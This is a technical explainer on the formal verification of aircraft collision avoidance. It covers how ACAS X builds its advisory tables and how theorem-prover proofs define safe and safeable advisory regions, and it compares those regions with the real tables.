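# Formal verification of aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X, its neural compressions, and DAIDALUS

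## Collision avoidance systems and what a proof about them claims

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. In aircraft collision avoidance, the system is software that tracks nearby traffic and guides a pilot or an autopilot to keep clear of it. Researchers have applied formal verification to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed under the leadership of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and to neural networks trained to replace the large decision tables in its version for uncrewed aircraft. NASA has also applied it to DAIDALUS, its algorithms for helping remote pilots keep their distance from other traffic.

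### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Collision avoidance is the last of the three layers of conflict management defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes all three. Long before a flight, planners lay out airspace to keep routes apart and limit traffic to what controllers can handle. During the flight, air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart. Collision avoidance is for when both layers have failed. It includes a controller's late warning, the pilot's visual lookout, and airborne equipment that works independently of the ground.

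A pilot on board watches for traffic and steers away from threats, a duty known as see and avoid. An uncrewed aircraft instead needs a detect and avoid (DAA) function, made up of sensors, software and a display for the remote pilot. DAA spans two of the layers. Stroeve and Kroon (2025) distinguish two functions in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*. The remain-well-clear function gives the remote pilot early guidance to keep a conflict from becoming a collision hazard, and the collision avoidance function issues last-resort instructions. "Well clear" here is a separation standard with distance and time thresholds, and it covers a much larger volume than the one that counts as a near collision.

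Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when the two are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes this zone as a flat puck around the ownship that the intruder must never enter. To keep the intruder out, the system issues an advisory, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" or "do not descend". When no action is necessary, the system outputs "clear of conflict" (COC).

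*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the collision rate for jet transports at one per 100 million flight hours. Collisions are too rare for any flight-test program to measure an improvement, so designers have to judge a new system largely by its behavior in models of encounters.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

For decades, the last-resort collision avoidance equipment on airliners has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which regulators require on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the unit then chooses an advisory. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and computes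 the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. It chooses the direction that gives more separation and the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough. TCAS never advises a turn. When both aircraft carry it, the two units exchange messages so that they do not both climb.

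Over the years, engineers added heuristics to those simple steps to handle sensor noise, slow pilots, advisory reversals and multiple intruders. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, call the resulting logic difficult to modify and hard to combine with new sources of surveillance, which include satellite-based position reports. The logic also relies on a single deterministic prediction of what pilots will do, but radar recordings show that pilots often do something else. Over Überlingen in 2002, one pilot descended on a controller's instruction despite a TCAS advisory to climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues also report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no collision risk, and plans to fly aircraft closer together would make such unnecessary alerts more common.

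ACAS X drops most of the hand-written rules for choosing an advisory. Its designers specify a probabilistic model of an encounter and a list of penalties, and a computer calculates the best advisory for every situation in advance. The result is a score table, a large array of numbers that the equipment reads in flight. Engineers can change the system's behavior by recalculating the table, without changing the code.

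### Making the score table

The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and penalties for what happens along the way. In ACAS X, a state records the aircraft's relative position and motion, and the actions are the advisories and COC. An NMAC carries a very large penalty and an advisory a small one, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb. Without a penalty for advisories, the optimal policy would be to alert at the slightest risk, and pilots would stop trusting the system.

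Position and speed vary continuously, so the designers first lay a grid over them. The grid points are the cut-points of the table. Dynamic programming then works backward from the moment of closest approach, where the cost of each state is known: high if the aircraft are in an NMAC, zero if they are not. For a state *s* one step earlier, the expected cost of an action *a* is

Q(*s*, *a*) = c(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*)

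where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to the next state *s′*, the sum runs over all next states, and V(*s′*) is the cost of the best action there. The smallest Q in a state becomes that state's V, and the calculation moves back another step. Each state needs only one look ahead, so the method accounts for every possible trajectory without listing any of them.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for an NMAC and 10 for an advisory. In a "late" state, shortly before the aircraft pass, the chance of an NMAC is 2% with COC and 0.2% with a climb. In an "early" state one step before, a climb removes all risk, while COC leads to the late state with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a state with no risk.

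| State | Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Late | COC | 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 |
| Late | Climb | 10 + 0.002 × 10,000 = 30 |
| Early | COC | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Early | Climb | 10 |

In the late state, climbing has a much lower expected cost than COC. In the early state, COC has the lower expected cost, 6 compared with 10, because most of these encounters resolve themselves and there is still time to climb if they don't. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of the ACAS X logic, where the best action for two level aircraft at nearly the same altitude can be to wait and see which ends up higher. In the example, waiting leads to an NMAC that an immediate climb would have avoided in 0.2 × 0.002, or 4 in every 10,000, of the encounters that begin in the early state. If the cost of an NMAC were 20,000, the two early actions would have equal expected costs,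 and if it were any higher, climbing early would be better.

An optimal table can therefore contain entries that carry a small risk by design. Optimization minimizes expected cost, which is an average over encounters weighted by how likely the designers think each one is. It does not establish that an advisory avoids an NMAC in every encounter that starts in a given state, including the unlikely ones.

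In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of some 300 MB; the version that Jeannin and colleagues examined three years later had nearly 39 million grid points in two sub-tables. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the encounter once a second and reads the table. The true state almost never falls on a cut-point, so the software takes a weighted average of each action's scores at the surrounding cut-points and compares the averages. This can produce an advisory that is best at none of those cut-points. Suppose lower scores are better, and COC scores 0 at one point and 10 at the next, a climb scores 10 and then 0, and "do not descend" scores 4 at both. Halfway between them the averages are 5, 5 and 4, so the software chooses "do not descend". Finally, the software sometimes corrects the scores for things the table leaves out, such as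 the ground below or coordination with another equipped aircraft.

Kochenderfer and colleagues found that, in simulation, an early version of ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. But on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. They traced this to the optimization model, which did not explicitly represent such approaches.

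### ACAS Xa, ACAS Xu and DAIDALUS

ACAS X is a family of systems with a common design. ACAS Xa succeeds TCAS on airliners. ACAS Xu serves uncrewed aircraft and performs both detect-and-avoid (DAA) functions, remaining well clear and avoiding a collision. Other variants serve small uncrewed aircraft (sXu), rotorcraft (Xr), and special operations (Xo, which shares a standard with Xa).

DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) does part of the same job as ACAS Xu. Stroeve and Kroon describe it as a rule-based system that users tune through configuration parameters, whereas ACAS Xu reads its advice from about 5 GB of optimized tables. DAIDALUS takes the positions and velocities of the aircraft as given and does not process raw sensor data.

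| | ACAS Xa | ACAS Xu | DAIDALUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Pilots of crewed airliners | Uncrewed aircraft and their remote pilots | Remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft |
| Maneuver | Climb or descend | Turn, climb or descend | Ranges of heading, speed, vertical rate and altitude to avoid or use |
| Purpose | Last-resort collision avoidance | Remaining well clear and collision avoidance | Remaining well clear |
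| US standard | DO-385A | DO-386 | DO-365 series, as a reference implementation |

The standards in the last row come from RTCA, the US body in which industry and regulators agree on requirements for avionics. RTCA's DO-386, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), is 1,935 pages long. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes equivalents for both ACAS X systems. Its equivalent for ACAS Xa is *ED-256A* (2023).

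ACAS Xa has the broadest legal acceptance. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, applicable from 3 November 2022, brought it into the international rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets airliners carry it in place of the current TCAS version. US operating rules accept either system, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA by Maggard (2023). However, when Maggard spoke in September 2023, nobody had applied for certification under the FAA's ACAS Xa equipment standard. A June status report from the FAA (2026) still lists the agency's guidance on approving DO-385A equipment for installation as pending, with an estimated date of April 2027.

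The main step for uncrewed aircraft came in February 2026, when the FAA signed Technical Standard Order C211a, according to its March status report (FAA, 2026). The order sets a minimum standard for DAA equipment and draws on both DO-386 and DO-365C. The accompanying guidance is not due before June 2028, and RTCA is already working on DO-365D, the successor to DO-365C. In Europe, ACAS Xu had not been approved for operations when EUROCONTROL issued its guide in April 2025.

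### A proof about a model

A model-relative proof shows that a system meets a specification in every behavior of a stated mathematical model. The model defines how the aircraft, pilots and sensors can behave, and the specification defines what must always hold. The proof also includes an argument, which others can check, that the model satisfies the specification. It does not cover behavior outside the model.

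A very small case illustrates the model, the specification and the argument. In the model, the intruder holds its altitude, the ownship starts 300 ft above it, and the ownship's pilot obeys "do not descend" at once. The specification is that no NMAC ever occurs. The argument is that the height difference starts at 300 ft and never decreases, while an NMAC requires a height difference of 100 ft or less. This covers every horizontal speed, direction of approach and rate of climb, which is an infinite number of flights that a simulation could only sample.

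Whether the theorem holds depends on its assumptions about how the pilot flies. If the ownship is descending at 1,500 ft/min when the advisory arrives, and its pilot takes five seconds to respond and then levels off at 0.25 g, the aircraft loses about 164 ft. That leaves 136 ft of separation, and the theorem holds. At 2,000 ft/min, with the same advisory and specification, the aircraft loses about 236 ft. That leaves only 64 ft, and the theorem is false.

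Jeannin and colleagues point out that no flyable advisory can prevent an NMAC between two aircraft that meet head-on at the same altitude and are already too close to maneuver. Nobody can therefore prove that ACAS X always prevents NMACs. A provable claim has to be conditional, stating that following a particular advisory avoids an NMAC if the encounter starts in one of a specified set of states.

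Real models involve differential equations, delays and many separate cases, and a proof on paper can easily miss a case. The ACAS X and DAIDALUS researchers therefore used interactive theorem provers. The user writes the model and the specification in a formal language, then directs the proof with commands, for instance to split a claim into cases or to reason by induction. The prover accepts a step only if its built-in rules of logic permit it. It finds some steps without help, but the user has to supply the idea for the rest. Others can rerun the finished proof file from the beginning without trusting its author or following the reasoning. Jeannin and colleagues put their models and proofs online in this form. A rerun still relies on the prover's own code being correct, and it cannot show whether the formal definitions describe an aircraft properly, so a person has to read them and judge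 that.

The proof does not establish that its model matches real air traffic, which has to be judged separately. Jeannin and colleagues assume that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known perfectly, that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the ownship never turns. They defend the straight-line assumption on the ground that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about traffic and has to be supported by radar records and flight tests.

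The second link is between the object in the theorem and the software in the aircraft. A proof may concern an algorithm or a set of safety conditions, while the equipment runs compiled code on a particular processor, alongside sensor processing. For ACAS X, the comparison by Jeannin and colleagues covers the score table but not the corrections that the system applies in flight. The ACAS Xa standard, according to its GlobalSpec catalog entry, contains required and suggested algorithms, as well as bench tests that manufacturers use to show that their own equipment complies. Maggard explains that the FAA also expects Level B of DO-178C, the second most demanding level of the aviation software standard, wherever a fault could cause a wrong or missing advisory without warning the crew.

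## Proving when an ACAS X advisory is safe

Verifying ACAS X directly would require following the aircraft's motion from every part of the score table. In the version available in 2014, the table divided a five-dimensional space of encounters into 29,212,664 interpolation regions, which made a direct proof infeasible. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, left the table out of the theorem. They modeled encounters themselves and derived a safe region for each advisory, which is a set of states from which obeying the advisory forever prevents an NMAC. The region depends on how aircraft move and how pilots respond, so engineers can reuse it when the table changes.

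The team carried out these first proofs in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues published an extended version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, online in 2016 and in a journal's 2017 volume. They used the successor prover, KeYmaera X, for most of the theorems and added advisories that the system corrects later. They still credit KeYmaera for three results: two on pilot delay and the reduction from three dimensions to two.

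### The encounter in the model

The model contains one ownship and one intruder. It assumes that their positions and speeds are known perfectly, that the intruder's velocity is constant, and that the ownship changes only its vertical speed. The aircraft's relative horizontal velocity is therefore constant.

These assumptions rule out an intruder that reacts, such as one with its own collision avoidance system. The assumption that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed is also doubtful in some encounters. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that an aircraft climbing or descending quickly may be more likely to level off than to continue.

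The pilot in the model always complies. After a limited delay, the pilot changes the ownship's vertical speed with at least a stated acceleration until it is within the range that the advisory allows. Two variables describe the advisory itself. The direction *w* is +1 if the pilot must fly at or above a target vertical speed and −1 if the pilot must fly at or below it, and *u* is the target. Five of the 16 advisories look like this:

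| Advisory | *w* | Target *u* (ft/min) | Minimum acceleration | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb (DNC) | −1 | 0 | g/4 | 5 s |
| Do not descend (DND) | +1 | 0 | g/4 | 5 s |
| Maintain climb (MCL) | +1 | current rate | g/4 | 5 s |
| Climb at 1,500 or more (CL1500) | +1 | +1,500 | g/4 | 5 s |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more (SCL2500) | +1 | +2,500 | g/3 | 3 s |

The pilot responds faster and harder to the last advisory because that advisory can only follow an earlier one. The scheme cannot represent "multi-threat level-off", an instruction that ACAS X issues only in encounters with several intruders, so the proofs do not cover it.

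All vertical speeds in the equations are relative to the intruder, but an advisory refers to the ownship's actual climb rate. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out this difference in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. For example, if the intruder is descending at 1,000 ft/min, CL1500 becomes a relative target of 2,500 ft/min.

The speeds, the accelerations and the NMAC zone's dimensions remain symbols in the proof, so a single theorem holds for any values that satisfy a few simple conditions, such as a positive minimum acceleration.

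### The encounter as a program

The team wrote the model as a hybrid program, which mixes discrete decisions with motion governed by differential equations. Its language is part of differential dynamic logic (dL), the logic that both provers implement. The program needs only a few constructs:

- `x := 5` sets *x* to 5, and `x := *` sets it to any real number at all.
- `?P` tests the condition P. If P is false, the run ends there.
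- `A; B` runs A and then B, while `A ∪ B` runs either one.
- `(A)*` runs A any number of times, including none.
- `{x′ = f & P}` lets *x* change at the rate *f* for any length of time, as long as P stays true.

The simplest version of the model assumes a head-on encounter and a pilot who responds immediately. In it, *r* is the horizontal distance to the intruder, *h* is the intruder's height above the ownship, and *c* is the closing speed. The ownship has vertical speed *v* and vertical acceleration *a*, and *b* is the minimum acceleration for compliance. The NMAC zone has radius R (500 ft) and half-height H (100 ft). With these symbols, the theorem is:

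```
1  R ≥ 0 ∧ H > 0 ∧ c ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ (w = −1 ∨ w = 1) ∧ Safe(r,h,v,w,u)  →
2  [( ( ?true  ∪
3       ( (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := *; ?Safe(r,h,v,w,u); advisory := (w,u) ) );
4     a := *;
5     { r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  w·v ≥ w·u ∨ w·a ≥ b }
6   )*]  ( |r| > R ∨ |h| > H )
```

Line 1 is the precondition. It includes the basic conditions on the constants and requires the encounter to start in the safe region of some initial advisory. The formula `Safe` defines that region, and finding it was the main task.

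Lines 2 and 3 represent ACAS X. The system can keep the current advisory, because the test `?true` always succeeds. It can also issue a new advisory with any direction and target, provided the encounter is inside that advisory's safe region. The real system chooses by comparing scores in a table, but the program allows every new advisory that passes the safe-region test, so the theorem covers any table whose advisories all pass it.

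In line 4 the pilot picks an acceleration *a*. Line 5 describes the resulting motion. The distance shrinks at the closing speed, the intruder's relative height falls as the ownship climbs, and the ownship's vertical speed changes at the rate *a*. The condition after the `&` defines compliance. For a climb advisory, the ownship must already be climbing at the target rate or faster, or be accelerating upward at *b* or more. A pilot who climbs harder than required also complies.

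The star in line 6 repeats the whole sequence, so a run can include many advisories and many changes of acceleration. The line ends with the postcondition that there is no NMAC.

The whole theorem has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of the program α. The motion in line 5 can stop after any length of time, so every moment of a flight is the end of some run. Prebet and Platzer (2026) explain in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* that a proof for all possible stopping times amounts to a proof that the property holds throughout the motion.

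### Defining the safe region

The program allows infinitely many flights, but one of them is the worst case. If the advisory is a climb and the ownship's vertical speed *v* is below the target *u*, the pilot who complies as little as possible accelerates at exactly *b* until the vertical speed reaches *u*, then holds it there. Jeannin and colleagues call this the nominal trajectory.

Acceleration lasts for (*u* − *v*)/*b* seconds, and during that time the ownship's height after *t* seconds is

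*vt* + *bt*²/2,

which traces a parabola. From then on the vertical speed is constant, so the path is a straight line. Adding the height at the end of the parabola to the height gained afterward gives

*ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*b*).

The second term is the height the ownship loses compared with an aircraft that climbs at *u* from the start. If the ownship is already climbing faster than the target rate, the nominal trajectory has no parabola and is a straight line at the target rate.

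Every compliant flight stays on or above the nominal trajectory. Now imagine the NMAC zone, a rectangle in side view, moving along that trajectory with the ownship at its center. The intruder is safe if it is always ahead of the rectangle, behind it or below it. In symbols, an intruder at (*r*, *h*) is in the safe region if, for every time *t* ≥ 0, with *n*(*t*) as the nominal height,

|*r* − *ct*| > R or *h* − *n*(*t*) < −H.

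This is the implicit formulation. An intruder above the rectangle does not count as safe, because the pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires and reach it. The same definition applies to descend advisories, with up and down reversed.

The implicit formulation suits the proof. Because the program can loop any number of times, the proof needs an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after each pass through the loop and implies the postcondition. Here the invariant is that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory. The precondition makes it true at the start, and the test in line 3 keeps it true when the advisory changes. It stays true through the flight in line 5 because, after a few seconds of compliance, the ownship is at least as high as the nominal trajectory and climbing at least as fast, so the worst case from there is no lower than the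 original one. The invariant rules out an NMAC at the current moment because the definition of the safe region includes *t* = 0.

For checking a table, the implicit formulation is awkward because it refers to infinitely many times. The team also derived an explicit formulation, which needs only a few arithmetic comparisons. They traced which part of the moving rectangle forms the edge of the safe region at each distance. For an ownship that is descending (*v* < 0) when it receives a climb advisory or "do not descend", the edge has four parts:

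| Distance *r* to the intruder | What forms the edge | The intruder is safe if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|
| From −R to −R − *cv*/*b* | Rear lower corner, going down the parabola | *b*(*r* + R)²/(2*c*²) + *v*(*r* + R)/*c* − H |
| From there to R − *cv*/*b* | Bottom side, at the lowest point | −*v*²/(2*b*) − H |
| From there to R + *c*(*u* − *v*)/*b* | Front lower corner, going up the parabola | *b*(*r* − R)²/(2*c*²) + *v*(*r* − R)/*c* − H |
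| Beyond that | Front lower corner, on the straight line | *u*(*r* − R)/*c* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*b*) − H |

An intruder more than 500 ft behind the ownship is safe at any height, because the two aircraft are moving apart. Two more formulas cover targets in the opposite direction, such as "do not descend at more than 500 ft/min", which still lets the ownship descend.

The team then had to use the prover to confirm that the implicit and explicit formulations describe the same region. Otherwise, an algebra mistake in the table above could have made their comparison program check a different region from the one they had proved safe. The proof let them replace the implicit region in the theorem with the explicit one and keep the guarantee.

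### A worked case

Suppose the ownship is descending at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min) when it receives CL1500. The intruder is straight ahead, flying level at the same altitude, and the aircraft are closing at 500 ft/s (about 300 knots). The pilot responds at once with the minimum acceleration of g/4. How far away must the intruder be for the advisory to be provably safe?

With g = 32.2 ft/s², the minimum acceleration is 8.05 ft/s². The ownship has to go from −25 to +25 ft/s, a change of 50 ft/s, which takes 50/8.05 = 6.21 seconds. It continues to descend for the first half of that time and loses 25²/(2 × 8.05) = 38.8 ft, then regains that height in the second half. After that it climbs steadily, and its height above the starting point is

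25*t* − 50²/(2 × 8.05) = 25*t* − 155.3 ft.

To clear the intruder, the ownship must be more than 100 ft above it. Setting 25*t* − 155.3 equal to 100 gives *t* = 10.21 seconds.

| Time (s) | Vertical speed (ft/s) | Height relative to start (ft) | Distance closed (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.11 | 0 | −38.8 | 1,553 |
| 6.21 | +25 | 0 | 3,106 |
| 10.21 | +25 | +100 | 5,106 |

The aircraft close 5,106 ft in that time and must still be more than 500 ft apart horizontally at the end, so the advisory is provably safe only if the intruder starts more than about 5,606 ft away.

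The explicit formulation gives the same answer. Its last part applies beyond 500 + 500 × 6.21 = 3,606 ft. At that distance, the intruder must be at least 100 ft below the ownship to be in the safe region. The edge of the region then rises 1 ft for every 20 ft of distance (a slope of 25/500), so it reaches the ownship's altitude 2,000 ft farther out, at 5,606 ft. At distances under 3,606 ft in front of the ownship, the edge is always at least 100 ft below the ownship, so an intruder at the same altitude is never in the safe region.

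For example, an intruder that starts at 5,000 ft comes within 500 ft horizontally after nine seconds. A minimally compliant ownship is then only about 70 ft above it, which is an NMAC. A pilot who pulls up harder could avoid it, but the theorem has to cover every pilot who complies with the advisory.

### Pilot delay and clear of conflict

Pilots take a few seconds to respond, during which the ownship may do the opposite of what was advised. The next version of the model adds a countdown for this delay. Until it reaches zero, the pilot can choose any acceleration up to a limit, including one away from the target. After that, the compliance condition applies as before.

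The worst case now starts with a second parabola, in which the ownship accelerates the wrong way for the full delay. It then follows the original nominal trajectory, but starts lower and descending faster. In one analysis, Jeannin and colleagues used a delay of three seconds and a wrong-way acceleration of up to g/3. In the worked case, those values leave the ownship 123 ft lower after three seconds and descending at 57.2 ft/s. Because it must first reverse that descent, it ends up another 420 ft below where a steady climb from that point would have taken it. The ownship therefore has 643 ft to make up, including the 100 ft of separation, which takes 25.7 seconds at 25 ft/s.

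| Pilot's response to CL1500 | Intruder must start beyond |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 5,606 ft |
| After 3 s, holding the 25 ft/s descent until then | 8,606 ft |
| After 3 s, accelerating downward at g/3 until then | 14,860 ft |

The delay alone adds 3,000 ft. Allowing for the pilot to push the nose down during the delay adds another 6,254 ft, so the result depends heavily on how badly a pilot might plausibly fly before responding.

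The same mechanism handles COC, which has no target. When ACAS X issues no advisory, it can issue one at its next decision, one second later. The model therefore permits COC only if some advisory would be safe after the pilot's delay plus the time until that decision. Another clock ensures the system makes its next decision on time.

### Advisories that need a follow-up

A safe region assumes that the pilot may follow the advisory forever, but ACAS X often issues a mild advisory early in an encounter to avoid disturbing the pilot, then strengthens or reverses it if the threat persists. For this reason, when the team showed their first results to the ACAS X designers, the designers considered many of the findings of unsafe advisories to be false alarms.

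In the worked example, an ownship that obeys "Do not descend" levels off 38.8 ft below the intruder and may stay there. If it does, an NMAC eventually occurs, so the advisory is unsafe however far ahead the intruder is. This holds even at 20 miles, although in practice ACAS X would then have plenty of time to order a climb.

The 2016 paper defines an advisory as safeable if it is already safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. The proofs build up to safeable regions in stages, starting with a limit on how strongly the pilot can respond. Without this limit, the proofs could not bound the ownship's position when the second advisory arrives. The maximum acceleration and vertical speed are symbolic parameters, with typical values of g/2 and 10,000 ft/min. These limits give two extreme trajectories, one for the least vigorous compliance and one for the most vigorous. The intruder is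 safe if, whenever the aircraft are horizontally close, it stays more than 100 ft below the lower trajectory or more than 100 ft above the upper one. In the worked case for CL1500, an intruder 5,000 ft away is safe if it starts more than 30 ft below the ownship or more than about 799 ft above it.

Next, the team cut both trajectories off after a time ε, which produces a region where an advisory is guaranteed safe only for that long. This guarantee is very weak on its own. With an ε of five seconds, any advisory in the worked case counts as safe if the intruder is more than 3,000 ft ahead, because the intruder cannot get close enough horizontally in time. The proof also has to replace ε in the invariant with the time that remains, since an advisory that has been in force for two seconds needs to be safe for only three more.

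A safeable region combines this short-term guarantee with one that has no time limit. At time ε, the ownship is somewhere between its two extreme trajectories. The construction extends the lower trajectory from that point with the strongest available climb, and the upper one with the strongest available descent. An intruder is in the safeable region if it stays clear below the first extended trajectory or clear above the second.

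Suppose the pilot in the worked case follows "do not descend" for five seconds, then begins to follow a climb advisory of 2,500 ft/min, still accelerating at g/4. When the climb begins, the ownship is level and 38.8 ft below the intruder. It needs another 5.92 seconds to get 100 ft above the intruder, or 10.92 seconds in all. "Do not descend", which was unsafe at every distance, is therefore safeable beyond about 5,960 ft.

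KeYmaera X verified that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory is safeable when the system issues it. In the verified program, no more time can pass after ε seconds until a new advisory passes the safeability test. If none passes, the run ends, and the theorem still holds but does not cover the rest of the flight. This is unlikely because the construction requires the strongest follow-up to be safe for an unlimited time. However, Jeannin and colleagues state that they have not formally proved that the system can always find a safeable advisory.

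### From three dimensions to two

So far the aircraft have been flying head-on, but most encounters happen at an angle. The straight-flight assumptions make it possible to treat those encounters as head-on too.

Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight horizontal line at constant speed. Let *n* be the shortest distance between that line and the ownship, and let *s* be the intruder's distance along the line from its closest point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the horizontal distance *r* between the aircraft satisfies *r*² = *s*² + *n*². The intruder is therefore more than R from the ownship exactly when

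*s*² > R² − *n*².

If *n* is greater than R, this is always true, and the aircraft never come close enough for an NMAC. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one in which *s* replaces the distance and the NMAC zone has the smaller radius √(R² − *n*²). If the intruder's path in the worked case passed 300 ft to one side, the radius would be 400 ft instead of 500 ft, and CL1500 would be safe beyond 5,506 ft, measured along the path.

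The team proved this equivalence in KeYmaera as a separate theorem. The equivalence would not hold if either aircraft turned, because *n* would no longer be constant.

### The work behind the proofs

Jeannin and colleagues published these figures for the original KeYmaera proofs:

| Theorem | Time (s) | Memory (MB) | Proof steps | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit region is safe, immediate response | 76.2 | 104.8 | 310 | 10 |
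| Explicit and implicit regions match, immediate response | 68.0 | 79.1 | 749 | 13 |
| Implicit region is safe, delayed response | 214.5 | 347.1 | 1,835 | 16 |
| Explicit and implicit regions match, delayed response | 181.4 | 127.2 | 2,118 | 16 |
| Reduction to two dimensions | 2.3 | 40.3 | 17 | 8 |

The times add up to about nine minutes, and the proofs contain just over 5,000 steps. Adding pilot delay made the safety proof almost six times as long. These machine figures exclude the work people did to find the proofs.

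Most of that human work went into arithmetic. After handling the program and its differential equations, the prover still has to establish claims about all real numbers of a certain kind. Quantifier elimination turns such a claim into an equivalent one without "for all". For instance, "*x*² + *px* + *q* is positive for all *x*" becomes "*p*² < 4*q*". The method works for any claim built from polynomials, but it needs far more computation as variables are added, and the extended proofs involved 18 variables. The team had to simplify the formulas by hand before a computer could finish the proofs. They also wrote their own proof tactics, which are small programs that specify the steps the prover takes.

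In principle, quantifier elimination could have derived the explicit region from the implicit one automatically. Jeannin and colleagues judged that current algorithms would take too long, and that the regions they built by hand would be easier to read anyway. They had first tried to prove safety using only the explicit region, which was much harder. One of the main lessons they drew was to separate the safety proof from the work of finding the explicit region.

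Fulton and colleagues (2015) gave KeYmaera X a small core that alone determines whether a proof step is valid, to limit how much of the prover's code a reader has to trust. A mistake in a tactic can make a proof fail but cannot make a false theorem pass. The core is about 2,000 lines of code, according to the KeYmaera X project page. But the ACAS X proofs used the commercial program Mathematica for quantifier elimination, so they also rely on its answers being correct.

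### Sufficient but not necessary conditions

The team proved that if an encounter is in an advisory's safe region, following the advisory avoids an NMAC in the model. They did not prove the converse, that following the advisory when the encounter is outside the region can lead to an NMAC, and in some cases the converse is false.

One exception is a technicality at the edge of the NMAC zone. It occurs when two aircraft are exactly 500 ft apart horizontally and moving away from each other, with the intruder well above the ownship. A climb advisory fails the test because the formula requires the intruder to be either more than 500 ft away horizontally or below the ownship. But the horizontal distance is about to increase, so the ownship could cause an NMAC only by climbing infinitely fast.

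The safeable regions leave out more realistic encounters. Their formula requires a single follow-up, chosen at the start, that works for every way the pilot might fly the first advisory. ACAS X chooses the follow-up later, when the pilot's response is known. After a few seconds, the ownship might be well below the intruder's path, where the right correction may be to descend, or well above it, where it may be to climb. Neither correction works in both situations, so the formula can reject an advisory that ACAS X could correct.

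Assuming the worst possible pilot has a similar effect. With a delay of three seconds and a wrong-way acceleration of g/3, CL1500 fails the test in the worked case at 14,000 ft, even though a pilot who held the descent for those three seconds would clear the intruder easily. So when a table entry fails the test, engineers still have to find out whether the encounter is dangerous or the condition is too strict.

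## Comparing the ACAS X table with the proved regions

The safety theorem covers only advisories that pass the safe-region test, so applying it to ACAS X requires checking whether the real table's advisories pass. Jeannin's team checked a small part of one version of ACAS Xa, then every cut-point of the next version.

### From future flights to arithmetic

Each cut-point describes an encounter at a single moment, and the proof already covers every way the pilot could follow the advisory from there. A program therefore only has to look up the table's advisory, put the distance, height and speeds into the explicit formula for that advisory's safe region, and check whether the inequality holds. If the aircraft are not head-on, it first computes the equivalent head-on encounter. Prebet and Platzer note that the formula is also quick enough for a controller to evaluate in flight.

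The first check covered run 12, the July 2014 version. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues tested 4,461,600 head-on states in which the system had not yet issued an advisory, assuming the pilot responds immediately. The table's advisory failed in 44,306 of them, or about 1%. In 32,782 of those failures, a different advisory would have passed.

For run 13, the team checked the whole grid:

| Quantity | Number of values | Range |
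|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 ft |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 ft/s |
| Direction of relative motion | 37 | 0° to 180° |
| Relative altitude | 45 | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Ownship's vertical speed | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 | |

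Multiplying the seven numbers gives 648,591,384,375 cut-points. The stored table has about 39 million entries because it consists of two sub-tables. The first three rows give 698,819 combinations, which is the size of the smaller sub-table. The software can pair each combination with any vertical situation and previous advisory. Neighboring entries can differ arbitrarily, so the team could not use symmetry to skip any.

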